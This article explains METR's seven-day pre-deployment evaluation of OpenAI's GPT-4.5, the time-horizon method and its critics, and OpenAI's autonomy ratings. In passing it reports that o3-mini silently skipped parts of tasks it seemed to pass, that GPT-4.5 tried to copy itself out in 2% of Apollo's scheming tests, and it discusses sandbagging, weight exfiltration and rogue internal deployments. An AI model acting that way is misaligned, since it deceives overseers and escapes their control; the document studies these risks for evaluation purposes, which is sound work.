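# METR's pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025

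## Who tested GPT-4.5, and on what terms

GPT-4.5 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI released on 27 February 2025. Before the release, OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, work with an early version of the model for seven days. METR estimated that GPT-4.5 would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person around 30 minutes. This task length is the model's 50% time horizon, a measure that METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) set out in full the following month. GPT-4.5's results fell between those of two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1.

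A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before the public can use it. OpenAI (2025) described METR's evaluation in about a page of the GPT-4.5 system card. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests at release.

### METR and autonomy risk

METR (pronounced "meter") is short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR says its purpose is to find out whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. An agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps on a computer. A language model only produces text, so to act as an agent it needs a scaffold, which is software that runs the model and gives it tools. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits its work or runs out of time.

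METR expects that AI systems will probably be able to do most of what people can do at some point, and that systems more capable than people might then pursue goals that conflict with human interests, even if nobody intended this. Decision-makers might miss the danger or fail to coordinate, and events might move too fast for anyone to respond once the danger was obvious. METR therefore looks for early warnings. For most of its history, it has done this by measuring what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to AI research without human help. More recently, it has also studied whether agents would take actions that no human intended.

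The tests of GPT-4.5 concerned autonomy risk, the risk that a model acting with little human direction could copy itself, gain resources or speed up AI research. In the system card, OpenAI gives two reasons for concern about autonomy. People could misuse an autonomous model on a large scale, in operations that adapt to changing conditions and resist attempts to shut them down. Autonomy is also a precondition for self-improvement, resource acquisition and what OpenAI calls self-exfiltration (a model copying itself out of its developer's control), all of which could happen without a human intending harm.

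METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations, but it does accept access to models and free tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tokens are the small units of text by which companies meter the use of their models, so free tokens let METR run the models without paying, both for evaluations and for its general research and engineering. Its funding comes from donations, apart from a small share from a contract with the European AI Office.

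In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave the free access as an example. Her other example was donations from individual employees of AI companies. METR was then willing to accept these as long as none came from senior decision-makers and together they made up less than half of its funding. Its current published policy rules out all donations from employees of frontier AI companies. The dependence on access is harder to remove. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to see an unreleased model has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, even if neither pays the other.

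### Earlier tests of OpenAI's models

By February 2025 METR had evaluated several OpenAI models with the company's cooperation. METR's list of reports begins with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023, followed by GPT-4o in August 2024, o1-preview in September 2024, and o1 on 31 January 2025, in a report that also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR labels all of these, and the GPT-4.5 report of 27 February, "partnership". Its report on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, published two weeks before the GPT-4.5 report, is labelled "no company involvement". METR does this work partly to understand the models and partly to pilot arrangements for third-party evaluators, so the terms on which it tested GPT-4.5 were partly a trial.

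METR's evaluation of GPT-4o was less rushed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), METR tested a simple agent built on GPT-4o on 86 tasks in 31 families, covering software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general research and computer use. METR chose tasks that a model would have to master before it could spread copies of itself or accelerate machine-learning research. It compared the agent's performance with that of people working under different time limits, and found no significant increase in these capabilities over GPT-4. In a copy of the card posted on the forum LessWrong, the count is 77 tasks in 30 families, and OpenAI states that METR did this work after the text-only version of GPT-4o had been released to the public.

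METR ran o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on its autonomy tasks and its AI research and development tasks, and found that neither exceeded the best public model it had evaluated. But METR added that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A model might score higher with better elicitation, which is the prompting, tooling and tuning evaluators use to bring out the best it can do. When an evaluator has had little chance to do this work, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

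### What kind of model GPT-4.5 was

GPT-4.5 was the largest model OpenAI had made when it was released as a research preview, at first only to developers and $200-a-month ChatGPT subscribers. OpenAI did not disclose its size. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported outside estimates of 4 or 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, compared with perhaps 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. *GPT-4.5*, in the newsletter Interconnects, estimated 5 to 7 trillion, with large error bars. The model was certainly expensive to run, since OpenAI charged developers 15 to 30 times what it charged for GPT-4o.

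OpenAI built GPT-4.5 by scaling up pre-training, in which a developer feeds a model a very large amount of text and adjusts its parameters until it is good at predicting what comes next. OpenAI also calls this unsupervised learning, because nobody has to label the examples. According to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025), much of the progress in language models until 2024 came from making the models larger and giving them more data, but the returns had begun to diminish. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's first major attempt in some time to take this approach further. After pre-training, the company refined the model with worked examples and human ratings of its answers, much as it had done for GPT-4o.

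A reasoning model such as o1 also starts as a pre-trained model. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a reward for success, to teach the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. While working through these steps, the model can catch a mistake and try another approach. Kahn notes that such models owe much of their ability to the computing power they use when answering a question, whereas the older GPT models owe theirs to the computing power used in pre-training.

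GPT-4.5 did not go through that extra stage. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) says the model "doesn't think before it responds". A user could ask it to show its working, but OpenAI had not trained it to work through a problem at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, GPT-4.5 got 36.7% of the questions right, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 87.3% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at its high setting. GPT-4.5 did better than o3-mini on a test of general knowledge across many languages, scoring 85.1% to o3-mini's 81.1%.

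Because of these uneven results, OpenAI wrote in the system card that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model", meaning that it is not at the leading edge of what AI can do. OpenAI explained that GPT-4.5 had more knowledge and better writing than its predecessors, but no new frontier capabilities compared with the reasoning models the company had already released. It also scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research, OpenAI's research agent, on most of the company's own tests for severe risks.

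Within hours, OpenAI deleted the words "not a frontier model" from the card. Kahn says the reasons are unclear. Interconnects had objected to the words because GPT-4.5 was the biggest model the general public had ever been able to try, and considered it a frontier model with an unexciting release. OpenAI's own launch announcement placed the model at the frontier of unsupervised learning. The disagreement is mostly over the word "frontier". GPT-4.5 led in scale but trailed the reasoning models on hard multi-step problems. Its weakness on those problems matters more for autonomy risk, because long computer tasks consist of them. By OpenAI's own account, then, nobody had strong reason to think the model METR was testing was more dangerous than o1.

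### The terms of access

METR had seven days of access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 (a version saved during training), not the model that OpenAI released. OpenAI also shared some of its internal evaluation results, with context to help METR interpret them. OpenAI does not state how much the checkpoint differed from the finished model. It does warn, about the safety results in its system card generally, that exact figures for the production model may differ slightly because of system updates, final parameters and other factors.

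Within the seven days, METR ran what the card calls "quick experiments" on its autonomy tasks and its AI research and development tasks, using a scaffold it had optimised for o1. That passage switches from "METR" to "our" when describing the tasks, which suggests that METR's staff drafted it.

METR could check its findings against OpenAI's internal results. Its measurements seemed in line with the benchmark figures OpenAI had shared, and OpenAI wrote that the shared material made METR's findings more robust. METR considered it a promising direction for outside evaluators to verify a developer's internal results. That is reasonable for an evaluator with only a week, which is too little time to run every test from scratch. However, METR could compare its numbers only with the results it saw, and OpenAI does not list those results or explain how it selected them.

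OpenAI gives no dates for the seven days, and the only date in METR's list is that of its report, 27 February, the day of the release. The results appear in a system card of the same date, so METR must have run its experiments before then, but neither document shows whether it finished days or months earlier. The range of possible dates is wide, because Interconnects guessed from the model's 2023 knowledge cutoff that OpenAI had finished training it long before release. The documents also don't show how long METR had to analyse its results before publication, or whether OpenAI had them when it decided to release the model.

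In the METR section of the card, OpenAI does not say that METR received the final model before launch. It also does not mention giving METR a version without safety training (one not yet taught to refuse harmful requests) or permission to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further, for example on tasks like those in the test. OpenAI does not deny any of this there, so METR may have had more access than the card describes.

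OpenAI is more specific about its own testing. It ran automated evaluations throughout training and on early checkpoints, then a final round on the model it launched. For several tests, it reports scores from before and after it added safety measures. For example, GPT-4.5 scored 25% before the measures and 40% after on tasks related to acquiring resources. OpenAI could therefore test both the launched model and a version without the safety measures, while the only version it describes METR using is the earlier checkpoint.

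## How METR arrived at a time horizon of about 30 minutes

OpenAI gives the 30-minute figure in a chart caption, with a note that METR would publish further details later. The public account of how METR tested GPT-4.5 is a few sentences long, but Kwa and colleagues describe the general procedure in their March 2025 paper.

### The tasks

The measurement starts with computer tasks that a program can score. Each task consists of instructions, starting material such as code or data, and a scoring function. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections.

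HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 of the tasks, which cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning and take people between one minute and about 30 hours. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes 9 minutes. Writing a script to convert data between formats, using rules worked out from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a financial trading simulation run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours.

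RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, and METR counts each as eight hours of work. In one, the agent receives a language model with scrambled embeddings (the numbers that represent each word or word fragment) and has to recover as much of its performance as possible. In another, it has to predict the best settings for a large training run using only much smaller runs. The other 66 tasks take people between one and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR wrote these to also measure old models like GPT-2, which fail at anything longer.

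OpenAI's brief description of the tasks METR gave GPT-4.5 fits HCAST and RE-Bench, but OpenAI doesn't name the collections or give the number of tasks.

### From human times to a horizon

METR needs to know how long each task takes a person. For HCAST, it used the times of professionals with an average of about five years' experience, who worked in the same computing environment as the agents and earned bonuses for success and speed. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Its researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no usable success, including 21 in HCAST. RE-Bench problems have no natural finishing point, so METR set the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

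The agent then attempts each task about eight times, with the same tools as the people had. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure, so an agent that gets halfway through a research problem usually earns nothing. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the probability of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and b that best fit the agent's results. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that many crossword puzzles, for example, cannot dominate the result.

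Suppose that h is 30 minutes and b is 0.6, a slope chosen for illustration. On a 30-minute task, the two logarithms cancel and P is 50%. Halving the task length multiplies the odds of success by exp(0.6), or about 1.8, and doubling it divides them by the same amount. The model would succeed on about 65% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 35% at one-hour tasks and 14% at four-hour tasks. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which takes about 2.3 halvings, so the 80% horizon is about 6 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in their data, with 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

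METR may not have done all of this for GPT-4.5. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates with new measurements, says that a full evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, including repeat runs and checks for cheating. METR had only seven days for its quick experiments, so it may have used fewer tasks or attempts than in the March paper.

### GPT-4.5 beside GPT-4o and o1

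Kwa and colleagues report horizons for both OpenAI models that METR compared with GPT-4.5. They also calculated horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a public test built from real problems in open-source software, for which other annotators had estimated how long each problem would take a person.

| Model | 50% horizon on METR's tasks | 50% horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |
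| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 (from the system card) | around 30 minutes | – |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

On these figures, GPT-4.5's horizon was more than three times GPT-4o's, about three-quarters of o1's, and level with that of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). These ratios are reliable only if METR used much the same tasks each time, because the choice of tasks can change them a great deal. For example, o1's horizon is about four times GPT-4o's on METR's tasks but nearly nine times on SWE-bench Verified. The agents also differed, since METR ran GPT-4o with its basic scaffold and GPT-4.5 with one optimised for o1.

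OpenAI gives no confidence interval for GPT-4.5 in the text of the card. In an update that introduced a larger task set, METR (2026) estimates GPT-4o's time horizon at 9.2 minutes, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 18.1 minutes. Thomas Kwa puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction in a note for METR (2026) on the method's limits. For GPT-4.5, that would mean a range of roughly 15 minutes to an hour, and METR's quick experiments could have left more uncertainty than usual.

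Errors partly cancel when METR compares two models on the same tasks, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores. Even so, Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above another, and GPT-4.5 was about 24% below o1, a gap not much larger than that. The claim that GPT-4.5 was weaker is more convincing because it also scored below o1 on OpenAI's own benchmarks.

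METR doesn't seem to have followed up the estimate. GPT-4.5 isn't in the March 2025 paper's list of models and scaffolds, METR's January 2026 table of old and revised horizons, or the log of additions on its time-horizon page, which runs to May 2026. METR's policy is to publish a horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it "can stand behind", but it also says it has limited capacity and may skip models. GPT-4.5's absence therefore doesn't show that METR lost confidence in the 30-minute figure.

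### What the number does not mean

The 30 minutes refers to how long the tasks take a person. It measures the tasks' difficulty, not how long GPT-4.5 can run unattended. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent can also run for hours without achieving anything.

A model with a 30-minute horizon may succeed consistently on some half-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, so users can't tell from the horizon alone whether it can do a particular job. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

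The people METR timed were also new to each task, so a time horizon reflects what a freelancer could do in that time more than what an experienced employee could. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with METR staff on a few real problems from one of METR's own code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took the staff less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and o1 attempted it 31 times in total, and no attempt fully succeeded.

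Real work is also messier than the test. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a mistake is irreversible or the environment changes while the agent works. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8. They would score writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. On the HCAST tasks, each extra point lowered success by about 8%, after allowing for task length. This seriously limits what the tasks can show about autonomy risk, because a model trying to acquire resources in the real world would face opponents and costly mistakes, which METR's tasks mostly lack.

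Time horizons can be very different outside software. Kwa reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly.

### Statistical criticisms

Much of the criticism concerns the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, points out that only 14 tasks in the original set take between one and four hours. This is a bigger problem for later models than for GPT-4.5, whose horizon was nearer the middle of the range. But the choice of tasks affects every model. In a 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry considers it the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in both directions.

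In January 2026, METR expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228, corrected or removed some old tasks, and switched to different software for running the tests. The revision raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. GPT-4o's fell from about 9 minutes to 5 or 6. Comparing GPT-4.5's old figure with a newer one for another model is therefore misleading.

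The human times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. METR also leaves out the times of people who failed, although someone giving up after three hours is some evidence that the task is long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that counting these failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. The same correction would put GPT-4.5 at roughly 38 to 44 minutes. It would raise the other models' horizons too, so it gives no reason to think that GPT-4.5 was closer to o1.

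Critics also dispute the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simpler curve, based on a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success. With a 30-minute horizon, this gives 25% on one-hour tasks and 0.4% on four-hour tasks, compared with 35% and 14% in the logistic example. Ord's curve fitted the data about as well overall. However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord later concluded that the chance of failure probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao argues that the horizon curve can't show whether it does, because differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the same pattern.

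The 80% horizon depends even more on such choices. Barry found that reasonable alternative curves could double it for recent models. But Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR doesn't model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Since analysts of the same data disagree on the direction of the error, an 80% horizon for GPT-4.5 would be of very little use. The 6 minutes in the worked example only illustrates the arithmetic.

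*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) makes the criticism most relevant to GPT-4.5. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A small improvement in ability can therefore lengthen a model's horizon a lot within this range, and going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4o's horizon is inside the range and GPT-4.5's is at its edge, so GPT-4.5's longer horizon does not mean it could handle jobs three times as hard.

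Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. This suggests that METR's figures rank models well and space them sensibly, even where the minutes are doubtful. For GPT-4.5, this is a reason to trust its place between GPT-4o and o1 more than the 30-minute figure.

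The long-run trend also holds up well. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Kwa considers the growth rate a more important result of the original paper than any single model's horizon. Moss agrees that horizons have grown but finds that steady exponential growth and accelerating growth fit the data equally well, which makes long-range forecasts much less certain.

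### Horizons since GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 was not the leading model on this measure even at its release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the March 2025 paper, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up, with a doubling time since 2023 of about 131 days on METR's enlarged task set. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes in late 2025, and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at just under 12 hours in March 2026.

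By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". If a model succeeds at nearly every task, METR can't tell at what task length the model's success rate would fall to half.

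In November 2026, METR published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve quickly at work that a program can check, but did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

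## OpenAI's own results and the conclusion on autonomy risk

METR's experiments measured what GPT-4.5 could do. OpenAI reached the conclusion on autonomy risk itself, based on its own autonomy tests of the model.

### The autonomy tests

The shortest tasks came from OpenAI's job interviews for research engineers. GPT-4.5 solved 79% of 18 coding problems and answered 80% of 97 multiple-choice questions correctly. OpenAI cautions that a good score doesn't show that a model can do the job, because such questions take about an hour, whereas real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year.

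On SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a code repository and a description of a problem, and must fix the problem without seeing the tests used to check the fix. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 problems, and GPT-4.5 solved 38%.

The agentic tasks come closest to autonomy risk. In one of them, the model has to set up a server that lets other programs send requests to Mistral 7B, a small open language model. OpenAI also tests simplified versions and single steps of the main tasks. OpenAI doesn't explain why GPT-4.5's score rose from 25% before safety training to 40% after it. Differences in other parts of the two versions' training are a likelier reason than refusals, since safety training normally makes a model refuse more. OpenAI (2025) describes such differences between pairs of this kind in its system card for o3-mini.

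OpenAI reports in the o3-mini card that its leading models could not consistently finish the full tasks and did better on the simplified parts, so GPT-4.5's 40% doesn't mean that it could acquire resources two times in five. Automatic grading can also be too generous. When OpenAI's staff read o3-mini's apparent successes on the full tasks, they found that the model had left out major parts without saying so, in several cases by running an easier model in place of Mistral 7B. OpenAI describes no similar check for GPT-4.5.

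MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a given dataset. An agent usually has 24 hours for each competition, and OpenAI counts how often its result would have earned at least a bronze medal. GPT-4.5 reached that level in 11% of the competitions, or about eight.

Another test uses pull requests (proposed code changes) written by OpenAI employees. The model starts with the code as it was before the change and has to make the change itself. OpenAI uses the test to track whether models can take over the work of its research engineers. GPT-4.5 scored 35 percentage points below deep research.

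SWE-Lancer is built from real, paid freelance software jobs. GPT-4.5 completed 20% of the coding jobs and chose the right proposal in 44% of the management tasks, where the model picks the best of several proposals that other people have written. A random choice would sometimes be right in the management tasks, which makes that score less impressive.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | o1 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
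| Interview coding problems | 79% | – | 79% |
| Interview multiple choice | 80% | 80% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38% | 48% | 68% |
| Agentic tasks | 40% | – | 78% |
| MLE-bench | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| OpenAI pull requests | 35 points below deep research | 30 points below deep research | highest score |
| SWE-Lancer, coding | 20% | slightly lower | about 46% |
| SWE-Lancer, management | 44% | slightly lower | about 51% |

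### Was GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1?

The METR section of the card describes the benchmark results OpenAI shared as "between GPT 4o and OpenAI o1". This fits the SWE-bench Verified scores, where GPT-4o scored 31% in OpenAI's launch announcement, compared with 38% for GPT-4.5 and 48% for o1. On the pull request tasks, GPT-4.5 scored about five points below o1. The real gap may be slightly larger, because OpenAI later fixed a grading fault that could have lowered o1's score by a few points.

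GPT-4.5, o1, o3-mini and deep research all scored 11% on MLE-bench. Deep research was far ahead on most of the other tests, so MLE-bench is a poor guide to which of these models is more capable.

SWE-Lancer is an exception. GPT-4.5 earned $186,125 of a possible $500,800, slightly more than o1 and well above GPT-4o's $138,750. o3-mini earned only $89,625, even though it solved 61% of SWE-bench Verified. Success on SWE-Lancer may therefore depend on something other than the step-by-step reasoning that o1 and o3-mini are good at. GPT-4.5's lead over o1 is uncertain, because OpenAI counted one attempt per job and warns that results may vary a lot between runs.

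"Between GPT-4o and o1" is a fair description overall, but not for every test. Small differences in score deserve little weight, because one interview coding problem accounts for more than five percentage points, and OpenAI's confidence intervals reflect variation between attempts at the same problems but not variation from the choice of problems.

Another weakness of public tests is that a model may have seen the problems or their solutions in training. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* treats SWE-bench Verified as contaminated for this reason. A year later, OpenAI recommended a different test in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The agentic tasks and pull requests are better protected against contamination because OpenAI had not published them.

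### Why OpenAI rated autonomy "low"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was the company's policy on catastrophic risks when it released GPT-4.5. It has four levels for model autonomy:

- **Low:** the model can take single actions when someone explicitly tells it to.
- **Medium:** the model can reliably chain varied actions together and acquire resources, for example by renting a server or completing a freelance job. Alternatively, with basic scaffolding, it can carry out well-specified coding tasks on a simple repository.
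- **High:** the model can do open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a production codebase that would be a significant step towards improving itself.
- **Critical:** the model can survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal instruction, escape from its developer under current security, or do AI research entirely on its own.

OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 "low", judging that it did not advance self-exfiltration, self-improvement or resource acquisition enough for "medium". The company's Safety Advisory Group made the classification after reviewing the test results. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and makes the final decisions under the framework, although the board can overrule them.

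In practice, "low" meant that GPT-4.5 had not reached OpenAI's bar for "medium". The literal definition of "low" doesn't fit the model well, because it fixed 38% of a set of real software problems, which takes more than single actions on request.

OpenAI doesn't give that bar as a number in the GPT-4.5 card, but its other ratings suggest roughly where it was. In January 2025, o3-mini became the first OpenAI model to reach "medium" on autonomy, mainly because it scored 61% on SWE-bench Verified. Deep research got the same rating with 68%. o1 had not reached "medium" with 48%, and GPT-4.5 scored lower still. GPT-4.5's "low" rating was therefore consistent with OpenAI's own standard.

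However, o3-mini's score depended on the scaffold. It scored 61% with an internal OpenAI tool scaffold (on a slightly different checkpoint), but only 39% with a public one called Agentless, one point above GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had used only Agentless, it would have had much less reason to move o3-mini up to "medium". OpenAI describes GPT-4.5's 38% as its best internal result, so a similar jump is less likely but still possible.

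### The overall "medium" rating

The Safety Advisory Group rated GPT-4.5 "medium" overall because of two other risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and persuasion. OpenAI found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. In a simulated game testing persuasion, GPT-4.5 played a con artist and got money out of GPT-4o in 57% of conversations, more often than any other model tested, partly by asking for only two or three dollars. The group rated both cybersecurity and autonomy "low".

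The framework allowed OpenAI to release any model rated "medium" or below once its safety measures were in place, and the company had already released o3-mini and deep research with "medium" ratings for autonomy. The decision to release GPT-4.5 therefore didn't depend on whether its autonomy rating was "low" or "medium". Only evidence for a "high" rating would have mattered, and GPT-4.5 was far from that level, scoring 35 points below deep research on OpenAI's everyday code changes.

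OpenAI replaced this scale soon afterwards. According to the *o3 and o4-mini system card*, those were the first models OpenAI released under the second version of its framework. The new version has "high" and "critical" thresholds for three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Model autonomy is no longer a category of its own, so GPT-4.5's "low" autonomy rating has no direct equivalent in later cards.

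### What METR concluded

In the card, METR estimates that GPT-4.5 has a 30-minute time horizon and says its own results seemed in line with OpenAI's. METR does not rate the model's autonomy risk, endorse OpenAI's "low" rating or call the model safe to release. It warns that tests of a fully trained model "only allow third parties to make limited safety assurances". Stronger assurances might require testing during development, checking for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and allowing for abilities that the evaluators had failed to bring out.

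METR's estimate indirectly supports OpenAI's rating. A model that fails half the tasks that take a skilled person 30 minutes is unlikely to manage the long chain of steps needed to copy itself, pay for servers and avoid being shut down. But METR doesn't draw this inference in the card.

Another outside group, Apollo Research, tested whether GPT-4.5 would try to escape, rather than whether it could. Apollo, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing their own goals), told the model to pursue a goal at all costs and gave it a hidden place to write its thoughts. GPT-4.5 tried to copy itself out in 2% of cases. Apollo judged that it posed less risk from scheming than o1. This is mildly reassuring, although a low rate in staged scenarios may not carry over to real use.

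### Checking the developer's results

METR's interest in checking developers' internal results makes sense, because a developer can test a model for months, at every stage of training, with tasks and computing power that an outsider lacks. An outside evaluator can then check whether those tests were sound and whether its own results agree. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly argues that outside evaluators can help confirm that a company's internal tests measure the relevant capabilities and risks.

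OpenAI promised in its 2023 framework that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methods. METR's comparison of results was more limited, and OpenAI doesn't describe it as such an audit in the GPT-4.5 system card.

That comparison was still useful. METR and OpenAI used largely different tasks, so a serious fault in METR's setup would probably have made their results disagree. For example, if METR's scaffold had worked badly with GPT-4.5, the model might have scored below GPT-4o in METR's tests.

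The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds because OpenAI chose which results METR saw. If a developer shares only the tests on which a new model scores between two older ones, an evaluator whose own tests give the same order will report agreement, even if the developer has other results that give a different order. Such a selection could leave out results like those on SWE-Lancer, where GPT-4.5 slightly beat o1. There is no sign that OpenAI selected results to mislead METR, and it published the SWE-Lancer scores in the card. But an evaluator can't rule out selection without knowing what other results the developer has.

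Agreement on the order of three models is also weak evidence that the tests are accurate, because most people would have guessed that GPT-4.5, a much larger successor to GPT-4o without o1's reasoning training, would score between the two. Both sets of tests could have missed the same abilities, in which case they would agree but underestimate what the models can do.

### Harm before release

Six weeks before the release of GPT-4.5, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argued that tests like this one come too late to address some of the most serious risks. It says that testing cars, toys and medical devices before sale makes sense because they mainly endanger the customer, whereas a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company.

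Someone could steal the model's weights (its trained parameters) and use them without any safeguards. This risk lasts as long as the company keeps the weights, even if it withdraws the model from the public or stops using it internally. Employees could also misuse a model in secret, for ideological or practical reasons. Finally, the model might pursue goals that nobody intended. METR gives the examples of an agent that sabotages AI research, copies its weights out of the company or recruits human supporters, and adds that such behaviour could begin during training. A test just before release can't undo harm already done in any of these ways.

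METR therefore wanted companies to forecast what their models would be able to do and to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest. It also asked for better security, monitoring of internal use, more openness about unreleased models and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

METR objected to relying on pre-release testing alone, but it did not want companies to stop doing it. In a footnote, METR calls such testing "likely a necessary measure" because it can prevent harm by outside users, such as cybercrime or the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

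OpenAI could fairly reply that its policy already covered more than release. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to evaluate models before, during and after training, to tighten security for any model that reached "high" risk before safety measures were applied, and to stop developing any model that remained at "critical" risk after they were applied. OpenAI says it did test GPT-4.5 throughout training. But the public learned the results only on the day of release, so these tests could reassure only people inside the company.

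The argument applied only weakly to GPT-4.5. OpenAI had already released o1 and deep research, which were better at most of the relevant tasks, so an unreleased GPT-4.5 probably added little danger of this kind. The argument matters more when a company's internal models are well ahead of anything public.

OpenAI and METR both later moved in the direction METR had proposed. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "critical" needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. METR began assessing whole companies as well as single models. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly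 start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to shut down.

The companies had no right to approve that report before publication, though METR had needed approval for some earlier evaluation reports. The companies could still remove private information or drop out without anyone being told. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its judgment.

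## How far limited access could have understated the model

METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days, using a scaffold it had optimised for o1. Each of these conditions could have lowered the model's score, and so could sandbagging. Other errors could have raised the score, but errors that hide an ability matter most for safety.

### Why a failure sets no upper limit

If a model completes a task honestly, it can do the task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the scaffold may also have failed to parse its commands, the task may have been broken, or another prompt might have worked. No evaluator can try every reasonable prompt. Lawrence Chan, then a researcher at METR, wrote in December 2024 that elicitation can therefore prove that a model has an ability but rarely, if ever, that it lacks one.

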